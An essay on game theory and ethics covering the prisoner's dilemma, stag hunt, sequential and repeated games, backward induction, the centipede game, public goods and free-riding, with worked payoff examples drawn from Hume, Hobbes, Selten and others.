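# Sequential, many-player and incomplete-information games as models of moral interaction

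## The prisoner's dilemma and what a payoff table leaves out

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern laid its foundations in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), and it went on to reshape economics and much of the other social sciences. It also bears on ethics. When someone does the decent thing, such as keeping a promise, paying a tax or not disturbing a neighbour, how well they fare often depends on whether others do the same.

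The usual model of this predicament is the prisoner's dilemma, a table of eight numbers that shows in its simplest form how people can each act sensibly and all end up worse off. Its two players choose once, at the same moment, and each knows exactly what the other wants. Real dealings are seldom like that. People act in turn and meet again, live among thousands of others, and often have to guess at one another's motives. Game theorists have models for all of this, which are easiest to understand for someone who already knows how the table works.

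### Two soldiers at a mountain pass

The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit gave the dilemma a military setting in *The Emergence of Norms* (1977), and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics* (2021) retells her story. Two soldiers man mortars at a mountain pass while an enemy advances. If both stay, they will certainly halt the advance, but both will almost surely be injured. If both flee, the enemy takes the pass, then overtakes and captures them. If only one stays, he dies holding off the enemy, and the other has just enough time to escape. Each must choose without seeing what the other does.

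| | Soldier 2 stays | Soldier 2 flees |
|---|---|---|
| **Soldier 1 stays** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Soldier 1 flees** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

The first number in each cell is Soldier 1's payoff and the second is Soldier 2's. Staying is called *cooperating* and fleeing is called *defecting*. A *strategy* is a player's complete plan for the game. Here it is simply "stay" or "flee", because each soldier acts only once and has nothing to react to.

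The numbers are *utilities*, which measure how much a player wants each outcome, everything considered. Any four numbers in the same order would give the soldiers the same dilemma. Once players face uncertainty, the sizes of the gaps between the numbers also matter, and von Neumann and Morgenstern determined these from the gambles a person would accept. With these payoffs, a soldier is indifferent between certain injury (2) and a gamble with a two-thirds chance of a clean escape (3) and a one-third chance of death (0).

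If Soldier 2 stays, Soldier 1 gets 3 by fleeing and 2 by staying. If Soldier 2 flees, Soldier 1 gets 1 by fleeing and 0 by staying. Fleeing is better in both cases, so it *strictly dominates* staying. The same holds for Soldier 2, so both flee and get 1 each, although they would have got 2 each if both had stayed.

The outcome in which both flee is also the game's only *Nash equilibrium*, a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player gains by changing alone. A soldier who switched to staying while the other fled would drop from 1 to 0. No other outcome is an equilibrium, because if both stay, either can go from 2 to 3 by fleeing, and if only one stays, that soldier can go from 0 to 1 by fleeing too.

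The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) notes that each player needs to know only their own payoffs for this argument to work, since fleeing is best whatever the other wants or does. The argument also doesn't assume selfishness. Two charities that try to outspend each other on advertising, each for the sake of its own cause, can be in the same position. But the payoffs must already include everything the player cares about. A soldier who would rather be wounded beside a comrade than escape alone has different payoffs, and so is playing a different game.

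### The stag hunt

Changing one number is enough to show how different. Suppose that running away brings 1 whatever the other does, so that there is no longer anything to gain from a partner's loyalty:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 2 | 0 |
| **You defect** | 1 | 1 |

The cells show only your own payoff, since the other player's payoffs are symmetric. This game is called a stag hunt, after Rousseau's description of men hunting a deer. The hunt succeeds only if every man keeps to his post, but any of them may run off after a passing hare. The best reply to a cooperator is now to cooperate, and the best reply to a defector is to defect. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are therefore both equilibria, and mutual cooperation is better for both players.

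The obstacle to cooperation is risk. If you think the other player will cooperate with probability *p*, cooperating is worth 2*p* to you and defecting is worth 1, so you should cooperate only if *p* is above one half. In *The Stag Hunt*, Skyrms (2001) valued a hare at 3 and a share of the deer at 4, which raises the threshold to three quarters. He concluded that rational players can reach the better equilibrium but need some trust to do so. Trust does not help in the prisoner's dilemma, because a player who is certain that the other will cooperate still does better by defecting.

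A stag hunt and a prisoner's dilemma are easy to confuse because the outward activity may be identical. Skyrms (2007), in *Evolution and the social contract*, gives the example of two men in a rowing boat. If they sit side by side with one oar each, they are in a stag hunt, because a man rowing alone only turns the boat in circles. If each has a full set of oars, and both are so tired that they would rather camp on the near shore than row, though both would like to get home, they are in a prisoner's dilemma. If a hot dinner is waiting across the lake, each will row even if the other won't, so there is no problem of cooperation.

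### Where the morality comes in

The eight numbers in the payoff table contain no moral information. In Albert Tucker's story, which gave the dilemma its name, the "cooperators" are prisoners who keep silent to protect each other from the law, and it's far from clear that they ought to. The encyclopedia's entry on the game also describes two people who would each like to swap caps with the other, and who face the same payoffs as the prisoners. Neither does anything wrong by deciding to keep their own cap.

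An interaction becomes a moral one because of what defecting represents in the story. Defecting may mean breaking a promise that someone has relied on, taking more than a fair share, or free-riding, which is benefiting from what others contribute without contributing. It may also be plain harm, since with the standard payoffs defecting always raises a player's own payoff by 1 and lowers the other player's by 2. The New Rambler Review's *Where Do Norms Come From?* picks out similar everyday examples from Ullmann-Margalit's book: whether to pay one's income tax, vote in a general election, keep a promise, or cut across a neighbour's well-tended lawn.

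### Explaining morality and justifying it

Philosophers use such games for two separate purposes. Some want to *explain* why moral practices exist and last, while others want to *justify* a practice by showing that people have good reason to accept it.

In Ullmann-Margalit's example, a pledge to stay won't save the soldiers, since each would have the same reason to break it as to run. They need something that keeps them at their mortars, and she argued that norms do this, in particular the norm of keeping one's word and the readiness to punish those who don't. Piper (1988), in *Review of Edna Ullman-Margalit’s The Emergence of Norms*, objected that this dissolves the dilemma instead of solving it. Piper argued that wholly self-interested soldiers have no way out, while soldiers moved by honour never had the payoffs in the table and so had no dilemma to begin with, which means that in neither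 case has a norm emerged from the dilemma.

That seems right about the origin of norms, but it is a weaker objection to the more modest claim that norms, once people have them, keep such situations from going wrong. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri accepts the point about wording in *The Rules We Live By*, where she says that norms of fairness, reciprocity and promise-keeping "transform" such games more than they solve them. On her account, people follow a norm if they expect enough others to follow it and to think that they should, which makes their situation much more like a stag hunt.

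Richard Braithwaite was the first professional philosopher to apply game theory formally to an ethical problem, in his inaugural lecture at Cambridge in December 1954, and his aim was justification. *Theory of Games as a Tool for the Moral Philosopher* (Braithwaite 1955) asks how two neighbours who disturb each other by playing music, Luke, a classical pianist, and Matthew, a jazz trumpeter, should fairly divide the time. Luke's worst outcome is that both play at once, whereas Matthew minds that less than having nobody play. Matthew therefore has less to lose if talks break down, and Braithwaite's geometrical solution gives him the larger share of the time.

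One may wonder whether such an advantage should count towards what is fair. Suppes (1958), reviewing Braithwaite's *Theory of Games as a Tool for the Moral Philosopher*, admired the project but doubted that geometry would do much to persuade the two bachelors to take the arbitrator's advice. Braithwaite hoped that game theory might transform moral philosophy as statistics had transformed the social sciences. That hasn't happened, although David Gauthier and Ken Binmore later built whole moral theories on games.

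Explaining how a custom evolved does not justify it. Skyrms, whose models show how cooperative customs could evolve, says that this kind of analysis "does not tell you what to do", and adds that the social contracts people live under are not altogether admirable. The mechanisms that sustain promise-keeping can also sustain a custom of blood revenge.

### One story, changed three times

Two farmers each have a field to harvest. A farmer working alone brings in a crop worth 1. A neighbour's help adds 2 to that, and helping reduces the helper's own payoff by 1. If both must decide at the same time, without talking, whether to help, their payoffs match those in the soldiers' table. Each gets 2 if both help and 1 if neither does. If only one helps, the helper gets 0 and the other gets 3.

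Suppose instead that the corn ripens on different days, which is close to how David Hume told the story in *Of the obligation of promises*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*. The farmer whose corn ripens first sees whether the neighbour helps before deciding whether to help in return. That farmer can follow plans that the dawn table leaves out, such as "help if I got help". But a farmer who has already been helped gets 3 by staying at home and only 2 by returning the favour. The neighbour can foresee this and may never offer help. In Hume's telling, both lose their harvests because they don't trust each other. The dawn table also leaves out whether the farmers will meet again. If they expect to farm side by side for years, a farmer who refuses to help this autumn may lose a good deal of help later, and Skyrms shows that this kind of repetition can turn a prisoner's dilemma into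 a stag hunt.

Hume thought that two neighbours could agree to drain a flooded meadow they own in common, because each can see that the whole project fails if he doesn't do his part. He thought that a thousand never could. Some arithmetic supports him. If the work needs everyone and each person turns up with probability 0.99, independently of the rest, a farmer who turns up has a 99 per cent chance of success with one partner but only about a one in 23,000 chance with 999. If the work can be done with a few people missing, each farmer can stay home and still enjoy a dry meadow. Larger groups also bring anonymity. The course notes *Hume, Kant, & Nietzsche* (2023) explain that Hume thought self-interest too weak to sustain promises in a large society because most people will never find out that you broke your word. The payoff table becomes too large to write out, since twenty farmers with two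 choices each have more than a million possible outcomes.

In the example of two farmers whose corn ripens on different days, the one whose corn ripens first might feel guilty about letting down someone who has helped. If that guilt lowers the farmer's payoff by 2, staying at home after being helped brings 3 − 2 = 1, less than the 2 from returning the favour. (Any guilt above 1 would do.) The neighbour can then safely help first *if* the neighbour knows about the guilt, but people can't see each other's consciences. Such ignorance made no difference to the soldiers, who needed to know only their own payoffs, but it can determine whether a farmer helps first.

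The economist John Harsanyi gave this predicament its standard treatment in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III* (1967). He thought game theory was seriously flawed because it dealt almost entirely with players who know the whole game. A game has *incomplete information* if some player does not know a feature of the game itself, such as another player's payoffs, available strategies or knowledge. The farmer who cannot tell whether the neighbour has a conscience is in such a game.

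In a game of *imperfect information*, as distinct from incomplete information, the players know the game but not all the moves already made in it, including moves of chance. Card players, for example, know the rules and what everyone wants, but not how the cards were dealt. *Bayesian Games*, a set of lecture notes, explains that Harsanyi converted doubt about payoffs into doubt about an earlier move by adding nature as an extra player.

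Researchers have asked how people actually behave in such games for as long as the dilemma has existed. In early 1950 Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, two mathematicians at the RAND Corporation, had a pair of colleagues play a game of this form a hundred times. The players cooperated in some rounds, although the equilibrium was to defect in all of them. John Nash, after whom the equilibrium is now named, replied that the hundred rounds made up one long game, and that people can't reason backwards through all of it.

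Since then, researchers have used proofs to establish what follows from assumptions about the players, and experiments to test whether people fit those assumptions. They have also run simulations in which they program the players or let them learn by trial and error, and track how cooperation changes over many thousands of rounds. Most recently, they have given the same games to large language models, which are not naive subjects because their training text includes a great deal about the prisoner's dilemma.

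## Theory of games played in sequence: promises, trust and the last move

Hume's farmer, who has already had his neighbour's help and must decide whether to return it, is in a position that Thomas Hobbes had described almost ninety years earlier. In *Of Other Laws of Nature*, a chapter of *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes argues with a "Foole" who has said in his heart that there is no such thing as justice. The Foole thinks it is sometimes most reasonable to break an agreement, particularly once the other party has kept their side of it, because he has then had his benefit and would only lose by keeping his own.

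### The Foole's game

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy turns this into a game between two people, Claudia and Laura, who have promised each other a service. Claudia acts first. Laura sees whether Claudia has kept her promise, and then keeps or breaks her own. Game theorists draw such a game as a *tree*, in which each fork is a point where one player has to choose, each branch is a move, and each path ends in a payoff for both players. With the same numbers as in the soldiers' table, the tree has four paths:

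| Claudia | Laura, having seen this | Claudia gets | Laura gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| keeps her promise | keeps hers | 2 | 2 |
| keeps her promise | breaks hers | 0 | 3 |
| breaks her promise | keeps hers | 3 | 0 |
| breaks her promise | breaks hers | 1 | 1 |

The standard way to solve such a game is *backward induction*: working from the last move to the first, assuming that each player will make the choice that is best for them at each move. Laura moves last. If Claudia has kept her promise, Laura is like the farmer who has already been helped, and she does better by breaking her own (3 rather than 2). She also does better by breaking it if Claudia has broken hers (1 rather than 0). Claudia can work this out before she moves, so she expects 0 from keeping her promise and 1 from breaking it, and she breaks it. Both get 1, though they would each have got 2 if both had kept their promises.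 Claudia has reason to break her promise even if she disagrees with the Foole, as long as she expects Laura to agree with him.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the prisoner's dilemma points out that taking turns solves the stag hunt. A hunter who sees that the other has gone to his post gets 2 by joining him and only 1 by chasing a hare, so whoever moves first can safely go for the stag. In the prisoner's dilemma, the second player still gains by abusing the first player's trust, even after seeing it.

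On Hobbes's view, a more earnest promise from Laura wouldn't be enough, because Claudia needs to know that keeping faith will be in Laura's interest when the time comes, and words alone can't assure her of this. Even if Claudia could read Laura's mind, there would still be a difficulty. Sugden (1991), an economist, illustrates it with a puzzle from the philosopher Gregory Kavka. A billionaire will pay you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, a panel of extremely reliable psychologists judges that you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you ill for a day but do no lasting harm. The money arrives before you have to drink, and you keep it even if you don't.

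So you will have no reason to drink tomorrow. If you are rational, you know this tonight, so you can't sincerely intend to drink, and the panel will see that you don't. Someone who treats having formed an intention as a reason to carry it out can intend to drink, and so wins the million dollars and is sick for a day. Laura's problem is similar. If she always does whatever is best for her from that moment on, she can't sincerely promise to repay Claudia, even if Claudia can see exactly what she intends.

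### What a conscience changes

Guilt can make this exchange work, as it did for the farmers. Suppose Laura would feel guilt worth *g* if she broke her promise to someone who had kept theirs, reducing her payoff from 3 to 3 − *g*. If *g* is above 1 and Claudia knows this, both keep their promises and get 2 each. Claudia doesn't need a conscience herself, but Laura benefits from having one, and she never feels the guilt because she keeps her promise.

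This kind of conscience does not make Laura easy to exploit. If Claudia breaks her promise first, Laura still does better by breaking hers (1 rather than 0), and she has nothing to feel guilty about. Kavka made the same distinction between *offensive* violations of an agreement, which take advantage of someone who has kept it, and *defensive* ones, which respond to a partner who has broken it.

The game with guilt also shows why Nash equilibrium is too weak a test for games played in sequence. Suppose *g* is 2, Laura plans to break her promise whatever Claudia does, and Claudia plans to break hers. This is a Nash equilibrium because neither gains by changing her plan alone. Claudia would drop from 1 to 0, and Laura already has the most she can get once Claudia has broken her promise. But if Claudia did keep her promise, Laura would not carry out her plan, because she would get 2 by keeping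 her own promise and only 1 by breaking it.

In 1965 the German economist Reinhard Selten introduced a stricter test, for which he later shared a Nobel prize with Nash and Harsanyi, according to the economics website Econlib. A *subgame* is what remains of a game from some point in the tree onwards. A *subgame-perfect equilibrium* is a set of strategies that form a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, including those the players never reach. The test excludes empty threats, such as Laura's plan to cheat a partner she would actually repay. With *g* above 1, the only subgame-perfect equilibrium is for Claudia to keep her promise and for Laura to do as Claudia did. Without guilt, the only such equilibrium is for both to break their promises.

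### Dealing with the same people again

Hobbes answered the Foole that people will refuse to make further agreements with someone they know to have broken one. To model this, suppose that Claudia and Laura play the simultaneous prisoner's dilemma with the standard payoffs, and that after each round there is a probability *p* that they will play another, so they never know during a round whether it is the last. Each follows a policy of permanent retaliation, cooperating until the other defects and then defecting for ever.

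If both keep to this policy, each can expect

2 + 2*p* + 2*p*² + … = 2/(1 − *p*).

A player who defects now gets 3 in this round and 1 in every later one, which comes to

3 + *p* + *p*² + … = 3 + *p*/(1 − *p*).

Cooperating is at least as good if 2/(1 − *p*) ≥ 3 + *p*/(1 − *p*). Multiplying both sides by 1 − *p* gives 2 ≥ 3 − 2*p*, so *p* must be at least one half.

Defecting gains 1 today and loses 1 in every later round, so it brings no net gain if the players can expect at least one later round on average. Cooperation is worth 20 and defection 12 when *p* is 0.9, but about 2.7 and 3.3 when *p* is 0.25. The threat to retaliate is credible because, once both players are defecting, neither gains by being the only one to stop.

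One can also read *p* as a measure of patience, with payoffs in later rounds counting for less. According to the encyclopedia's entry on the prisoner's dilemma, people have used this idea, under either reading, to explain why villagers are more courteous than city dwellers and why customers tip better in local restaurants than in distant ones.

In a larger community, a cheat can look for new partners. For this case, Sugden proposed a "Humean" rule, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on ethics, under which people cooperate with innocent partners and defect on guilty ones. People become guilty by defecting on someone innocent, but not by defecting on someone guilty, so those who punish a cheat don't become targets themselves. If Claudia cheats Laura and everyone else follows the rule, Claudia can get no more than 1 from anyone she meets later. The threshold is still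 one half, but *p* is now the chance of another dealing with *anyone* in the community, which may be high even if she never sees Laura again. However, the rule requires people to know who is guilty, which becomes harder as the community grows.

### The trouble with the folk theorem

Both policies are examples of a family of general results that game theorists call the *folk theorem*. In its usual form, the theorem applies to games of indefinite length. A combination of average payoffs can be reached in equilibrium if the game can produce it, it gives each player more than they could secure against the worst the others might do, and the chance of continuing is high enough. In the prisoner's dilemma a player can always secure 1 per round by defecting, so the theorem covers every possible arrangement that gives both players an average of more than 1 per round.

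Some of those arrangements let one player exploit the other. Suppose that Claudia cooperates in every round, Laura defects in every third round, and each would defect forever if the other departed from this pattern. Laura averages 7/3 per round and Claudia only 4/3, but Claudia would get just 1 per round if she refused to go on. With *p* at 0.9, neither player gains by departing from the pattern. Universal distrust, in which both players always defect, is also an equilibrium for any value of *p*, because a player who expects the other always to defect does best by defecting too.

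This seriously limits Hobbes's answer to the Foole. Repetition can make promise-keeping rational, given suitable expectations about what others will do, but the same threats can sustain an unfair arrangement. According to the encyclopedia's entry on ethics, some equilibria may even allow the Foole to profit, especially if people like him are rare and others have trouble telling patterns of behaviour apart. Anyone recommending the Humean rule over the alternatives has to appeal to something else, such as fairness, or explain how people would come to expect that rule rather than another.

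### When everyone knows the end

Indefinite repetition can sustain cooperation because no round is known to be the last. Suppose instead that Claudia and Laura know they will play exactly a hundred rounds. In round 100, cooperating can't gain them anything later, so both defect. In round 99, they know they will both defect in round 100 whatever happens, so cooperating still has no later benefit and they defect. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Defecting throughout is therefore the only subgame-perfect equilibrium for any known number of rounds.

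Kavka worried that this might undermine ordinary dealings too, because all of them have some upper limit. A shopkeeper who can't make more than one sale a second, and won't live a thousand years, will sell to the same customer fewer than a trillion times. If both know this, perhaps they can reason back from the trillionth sale. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that such arguments assume a lot about what people can calculate and believe. In one version, the shopkeeper and the customer must each be able to calculate the day on which further dealings become too unlikely to be worth protecting. Each must also believe that the other has made the same calculation and expects them to have made it. A model with a constant *p* involves no such date, which seems closer to how most people see their future with a shopkeeper.

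Small relaxations of the theory have large effects even when players know which round is last. Two people who cooperate for all hundred rounds get 200 each, and one who defects only in the last round gets 201. If players ignore gains that small, cooperation until near the end becomes an equilibrium of a looser kind. Cooperation can also become an equilibrium if players lack the memory to count rounds and so can't carry out a plan such as "cooperate until round 99". But these models also have many uncooperative equilibria, and the encyclopedia calls it a little unfortunate that they attribute our capacity to cooperate to deficiencies of knowledge or ability.

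Selten thought the theory conflicted most sharply with common sense in the case of threats. In *The Chain Store Paradox* he described a game in which well-informed players can't be expected to follow the theory. A chain store has branches in twenty towns, and in each town in turn a rival decides whether to open a competing shop. If the rival stays out, it gets 1 and the chain gets 5. If it enters, the chain can accept the competition, which gives each of them 2, or start a price war, which gives each 0.

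In the last town the chain has no later rivals to deter, so it will accept a rival there, and the rival will enter. A price war in the nineteenth town can't change that, so the chain will accept a rival there too. By backward induction, all twenty rivals enter and the chain makes 40. But if the chain fought the first three and this deterred the other seventeen, it would make 85. Most people can see the appeal of fighting early, and Selten concluded that explaining such behaviour requires a theory of limited rationality.

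The *centipede game*, from Rosenthal's *Games of Perfect Information, Predatory Pricing and the Chain-Store Paradox* (1981), raises the same difficulty about trust. Sugden works through a short version in which two players, A and B, take turns choosing whether to stop the game or let it continue. Each time a player continues, that player pays £1 and the other receives £10 from a bank. A takes the first and third turns, and B takes the second.

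| How the game ends | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|
| A stops at once | 0 | 0 |
| A continues, B stops | −1 | 10 |
| Both continue, then A stops | 9 | 9 |
| Both continue, then A continues again | 8 | 19 |

At his second turn, A would get £9 by stopping and £8 by continuing, so he would stop. B foresees this and would stop too, because stopping would get her £10 and continuing only £9. A therefore expects to lose £1 if he continues at the start, so he stops immediately. Both leave with nothing, although two favours costing £1 each would have left them with £9 each.

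Rosenthal doubted that anyone should rely so heavily on the rationality of others. Suppose you can take a sum of money now or leave the decision to a sensible stranger, who will either give you a million dollars and receive one dollar, or leave you both with nothing. The stranger gains by choosing the million for you, but nearly everyone Rosenthal asked would have settled for less than a million in cash.

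He applied the same caution to a longer centipede game. He assumed, for illustration, that players are more likely to make the better choice the more they gain by it, and that everyone knows this. The player at the last move then continues with a probability of 10 per cent. This reduces the expected loss from continuing one move earlier, so the probability there is 22 per cent, and at the move before that it is about 36 per cent. The probability keeps rising towards the start of the game, and players at the early moves are certain to continue. A little doubt about whether the last player will stop can therefore lead rational players to trust each other for most of the game.

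### What to believe after a surprising move

The argument for stopping at once in Sugden's centipede depends on what B would do if A continued. But the same argument implies that a rational A would never continue, so it is unclear what B should think of A if he does.

A modest doubt is enough to change B's choice. She does better to continue if she thinks there is more than a 10 per cent chance that A will continue again at his second turn. Likewise, A does better to continue at the start if he thinks there is more than a 10 per cent chance that B will continue.

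In the late 1980s, several philosophers and economists, including Pettit and Sugden (1989) in *The Backward Induction Paradox*, argued that defenders of backward induction have no good answer to this puzzle. *Backward induction in games* (Rabinowicz 2000) summarizes their objection that the assumptions needed to defend the method are implausible, if not incoherent. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, for example, these assumptions require a player to remain sure that the other will defect in the next round, even if the other has cooperated in every round so far.

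Sugden's own argument starts from *common knowledge* of rationality, which means that both players are rational, both know this, both know that they know it, and so on. To show that A should stop, we have to show that continuing would be worse for him, which requires predicting how B would respond. But if A's rationality is common knowledge, B would be responding to something she knows cannot happen, so we cannot predict what she would do.

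Sugden then tries a weaker assumption, that the players firmly *believe* in each other's rationality and give up that belief only if something contradicts it. A would contradict it by continuing on his first move. B could then reasonably conclude that A is irrational, and a theory of rational choice doesn't determine how an irrational person will behave next. Yet backward induction works only if B thinks the chance that A will continue again is 10 per cent or less. Sugden concludes that the assumption of rationality contains a hidden assumption about irrational players.

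The mathematician Robert Aumann formally defended backward induction in *Backward induction and common knowledge of rationality* (1995). He proved that common knowledge of rationality leads to the backward-induction outcome in games where players move one at a time and see every earlier move. Backward induction has to give a single outcome for this to hold, and ties between payoffs can prevent that, as *A tutorial for computer scientists on finite extensive games with perfect information* (2022) explains. Aumann's definition of rationality was demanding because it required players to choose rationally at every point in the game tree, even at points they knew they would never reach.

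Critics focused on those unreached points, but Aumann (1998), in *On the Centipede Game*, showed that the result for the centipede doesn't depend on assumptions about them. It is enough that, at the start of the game, it is common knowledge that everyone will choose rationally at the points they actually reach. Aumann considers the furthest point that play could reach under this assumption. Suppose it were A's second turn. B would have continued just before, knowing that A would stop next and leave her with 9, although she could have had 10 by stopping. That would have been irrational, so play can't get that far. The same argument rules out B's turn, so A must stop at once, and nobody has to consider what an irrational A would do later.

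In *Rationality and Backward Induction*, Binmore accepts that Aumann's conclusions follow from his premises but thinks the model leaves out what matters. People judge a move by comparing it with what would have happened had they done something else. To call A's decision to stop rational, we need some account of what B would do if he continued, and B would be foolish to ignore the evidence that his continuing would give her. Aumann insists that his theorem implies nothing about such cases, so Binmore thinks it can't establish that stopping is rational.

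Aumann and his critics can both be right, because they answer different questions. Aumann proves what must happen if the players have a certain kind of knowledge. Binmore and Sugden ask whether someone still deciding what to do could use that knowledge as a reason. The critics seem to me to have the better case on this second question, but their objection doesn't refute the theorem.

The disagreement is about whether B should treat A's surprising move as a slip or as a clue. Selten had modelled departures from rational play as random "trembles", which carry no information about what the player will do next. If B sees A's move that way, she still expects him to stop at his second turn, and backward induction still holds. *A Necessary and Sufficient Epistemic Condition for Playing Backward Induction* (1994) shows that the method requires only that each player know the players will be rational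 later, whatever they did earlier. *Backward Induction* (2006) contrasts Aumann's approach with that of the economist Elchanan Ben-Porath, who assumes that players are certain of each other's rationality at the start but not after a surprise. Under Ben-Porath's assumption, B may take the move as a clue, and A no longer has to stop.

When the moves are favours and promises, it is often more natural to read an unexpected move as a clue to the player's character than as a mistake. If A has just paid £1 so that B could have £10, A may have made a mistake, but may also be someone who does favours and expects them to be returned. That possibility gives B a reason to continue that doesn't depend on A being irrational. Game theorists showed in 1982, before this dispute began, that even a slight suspicion that the other player is like this can keep two players cooperating until shortly before the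 game's known end.

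## Theory of games with many players: free-riding, thresholds and punishment

In the centipede game, a player does a favour for one person, who can return it. A farmer who helps to drain a meadow that a thousand people own does a small favour for all of them at once. The drained meadow is a *public good* because everyone in the group benefits from it, including those who did none of the work.

### The public goods game

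Economists model such cases with the *public goods game*. Four players start with 20 units each and privately decide how many to put into a common pot. The organiser multiplies the pot by 1.6 and divides it equally among all four, so every unit in the pot pays 0.4 to each player. A player who puts in *x* units, when the pot holds *C* units altogether, ends with

20 − *x* + 0.4*C*.

If all four players contribute everything, the pot holds 80 and each ends with 32. If nobody contributes, each keeps 20. If three contribute everything and one contributes nothing, the three get 24 each and the free-rider gets 44. Each unit contributed returns 1.6 to the group but only 0.4 to the contributor, who therefore loses 0.6 whatever the others do.

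With *n* players and a multiplier of *m*, each unit contributed returns *m*/*n* to the contributor and *m* to the group as a whole. The game is a social dilemma if 1 < *m* < *n*. If *m* is below 1, the group gets back less than was contributed, and if *m* is above *n*, each contributor gets back more than they put in. The soldiers' dilemma belongs to the same family. If two players each stake either 3 units or nothing and the multiplier is 4/3, the payoffs are those in the soldiers' table with 2 added to each.

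If the multiplier stays at 1.6 while the group grows from four to a hundred, the loss on each unit contributed rises from 0.6 to 0.984, but only because more people divide the same pot. The rise seems to confirm Hume's pessimism about large numbers. However, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an objection by Brennan and Brooks, who think that in realistic cases the temptation to defect depends on how many others cooperate and not on the size of the group. For example, a street's first lamp does more good than its twentieth, and each lamp gives the same light however many people use the street.

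### Schelling's diagrams

If players care only about *how many* others cooperate, two lines on a graph can replace the huge payoff table for a large group. The horizontal axis shows how many others cooperate. One line shows a player's payoff from cooperating, and the other shows the payoff from defecting. Social scientists call this graph a Schelling diagram, after the economist Thomas Schelling. The first two rows below give the points on these lines for the public goods game, if each player contributes either everything or nothing.

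| Others who contribute | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **You contribute** | 8 | 16 | 24 | 32 |
| **You keep your units** | 20 | 28 | 36 | 44 |
| **You keep them and feel guilty** | 20 | 21 | 22 | 23 |

The lines for contributing and keeping are parallel, with the line for keeping always 12 higher. However many players contribute at the start, each contributor does better by stopping, so the only equilibrium is at the left-hand edge, where nobody contributes.

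In the third row, every player has a conscience and loses 7 units for each contributor they let down. The lines now cross, because keeping is still better if at most one other person contributes, but contributing is better if two or three do. As in a stag hunt, "everyone contributes" and "nobody contributes" are both equilibria, with a tipping point between them. A group that gets past this point will reach full cooperation by itself, and one that falls short will return to none.

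If the lines are parallel, cooperation lasts only as long as the pressure behind it, but if they cross, a temporary push can be enough to change behaviour. Schelling's *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (1973) begins with a case that could fit either pattern. After a hockey stick injured Teddy Green's brain in 1969, *Newsweek* explained that players still wouldn't choose to wear helmets because many believed a helmet would put them at a disadvantage and others feared ridicule. If a helmet slows its wearer down however many others wear one, the lines are parallel and the league needs a permanent rule. Ridicule should fade as helmets spread, so if ridicule is the main obstacle, the league could drop the rule after a few seasons.

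The lines can also cross the other way, so that cooperating is better when few others cooperate and defecting is better when many do cooperate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* gives the example of policing. If there is no police force, joining a local vigilante group may make you much safer. If millions of people already pay for a police force, you may do better to enjoy the protection and keep your money. Free-riding is still a problem in such cases, even though defecting isn't always the best choice, unlike in a prisoner's dilemma, where it is.

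In Garrett Hardin's *tragedy of the commons*, each herdsman on a shared pasture keeps all the income from his cow but bears only a fraction of the damage it does. The lines spread apart because the grass is better when more of his neighbours hold back, so he gains more by grazing. Full cooperation would leave the pasture empty and feed nobody. The total payoff is highest when only some of the herdsmen graze, which leaves the question of who should hold back.

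### Free-riders and foul dealers

Philip Pettit thought philosophers were failing to distinguish two ways of exploiting a group. *Free Riding and Foul Dealing* (1986) is about this distinction, which he also set out in *The Prisoner's Dilemma and Social Theory*.

A free-rider, in Pettit's sense, defects because their own contribution is unlikely to decide anything. Suppose 25 people want a motion to pass and it needs 13 of their votes. One person's vote matters only if exactly 12 of the other 24 vote. If each of them votes with probability one half, the chance of that is about 16 per cent, and if each votes with probability 0.8, it is less than one in a thousand. Someone who knew that their vote would be decisive would cast it.

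A foul dealer would defect even then. Pettit imagines a community of armed and violent people who would all be better off if everyone destroyed their weapons at an agreed time. A member who learns that all the others have done so has more reason than ever to keep a gun.

Free-riders and foul dealers also do different kinds of damage. In the public goods game, a lone free-rider leaves the contributors with 24 each, which is less than the 32 they would have had if everyone had contributed but more than the 20 they would have had if no one had. The person who keeps a gun while the others disarm leaves them worse off than when everyone was armed. Likewise, the soldier who flees alone leaves his comrade with 0 instead of the 1 he would have had if both had fled. A lone defector in a two-player prisoner's dilemma is always a foul dealer, so that game is a poor model of someone who dodges a small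 tax.

Contributors can complain that a free-rider didn't do a fair share, but not that they would have been better off never starting. Those who disarmed can make that second complaint, and can add that their good faith made them vulnerable. Pettit thinks resentment is reasonable in both cases, but that only the foul dealer gives the others reason to stop cooperating in return. Contributors can make the second complaint too if there are enough free-riders. If a second player in the public goods game keeps everything, the remaining two contributors get 16 each, which is less than they would have had if nobody had contributed.

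According to Pettit, free-riding doesn't require selfishness either. In his example, a cricket oval will stay in good repair if enough people keep off it. A utilitarian, who wants the greatest total happiness, takes a short cut across it because this saves considerable trouble and does no perceptible harm. The philosopher Derek Parfit had argued against such reasoning that a harm can be real without being perceptible, and that people should consider what they do together as well as what each does alone. Pettit found neither argument persuasive.

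This dispute arises only where a single contribution seems to add nothing. Even then, if the good has a threshold, a small chance of securing a large benefit for many others may justify contributing. The dispute doesn't affect the linear public goods game, where each unit contributed adds 1.6 to the total at a cost of 1, so someone who cares equally about everyone will contribute everything.

### Waiting for someone else to help

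Some goods need only one contributor. *Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann 1985) models the "diffusion of responsibility" that psychologists had described among bystanders, each of whom leaves it to the others to act. Suppose every bystander gets 4 if somebody helps and 0 if nobody does, and anyone who helps loses 1, even if others help too. You then do better by staying back if someone else is going to help (4 rather than 3), but better by helping if nobody else is (3 rather than 0).

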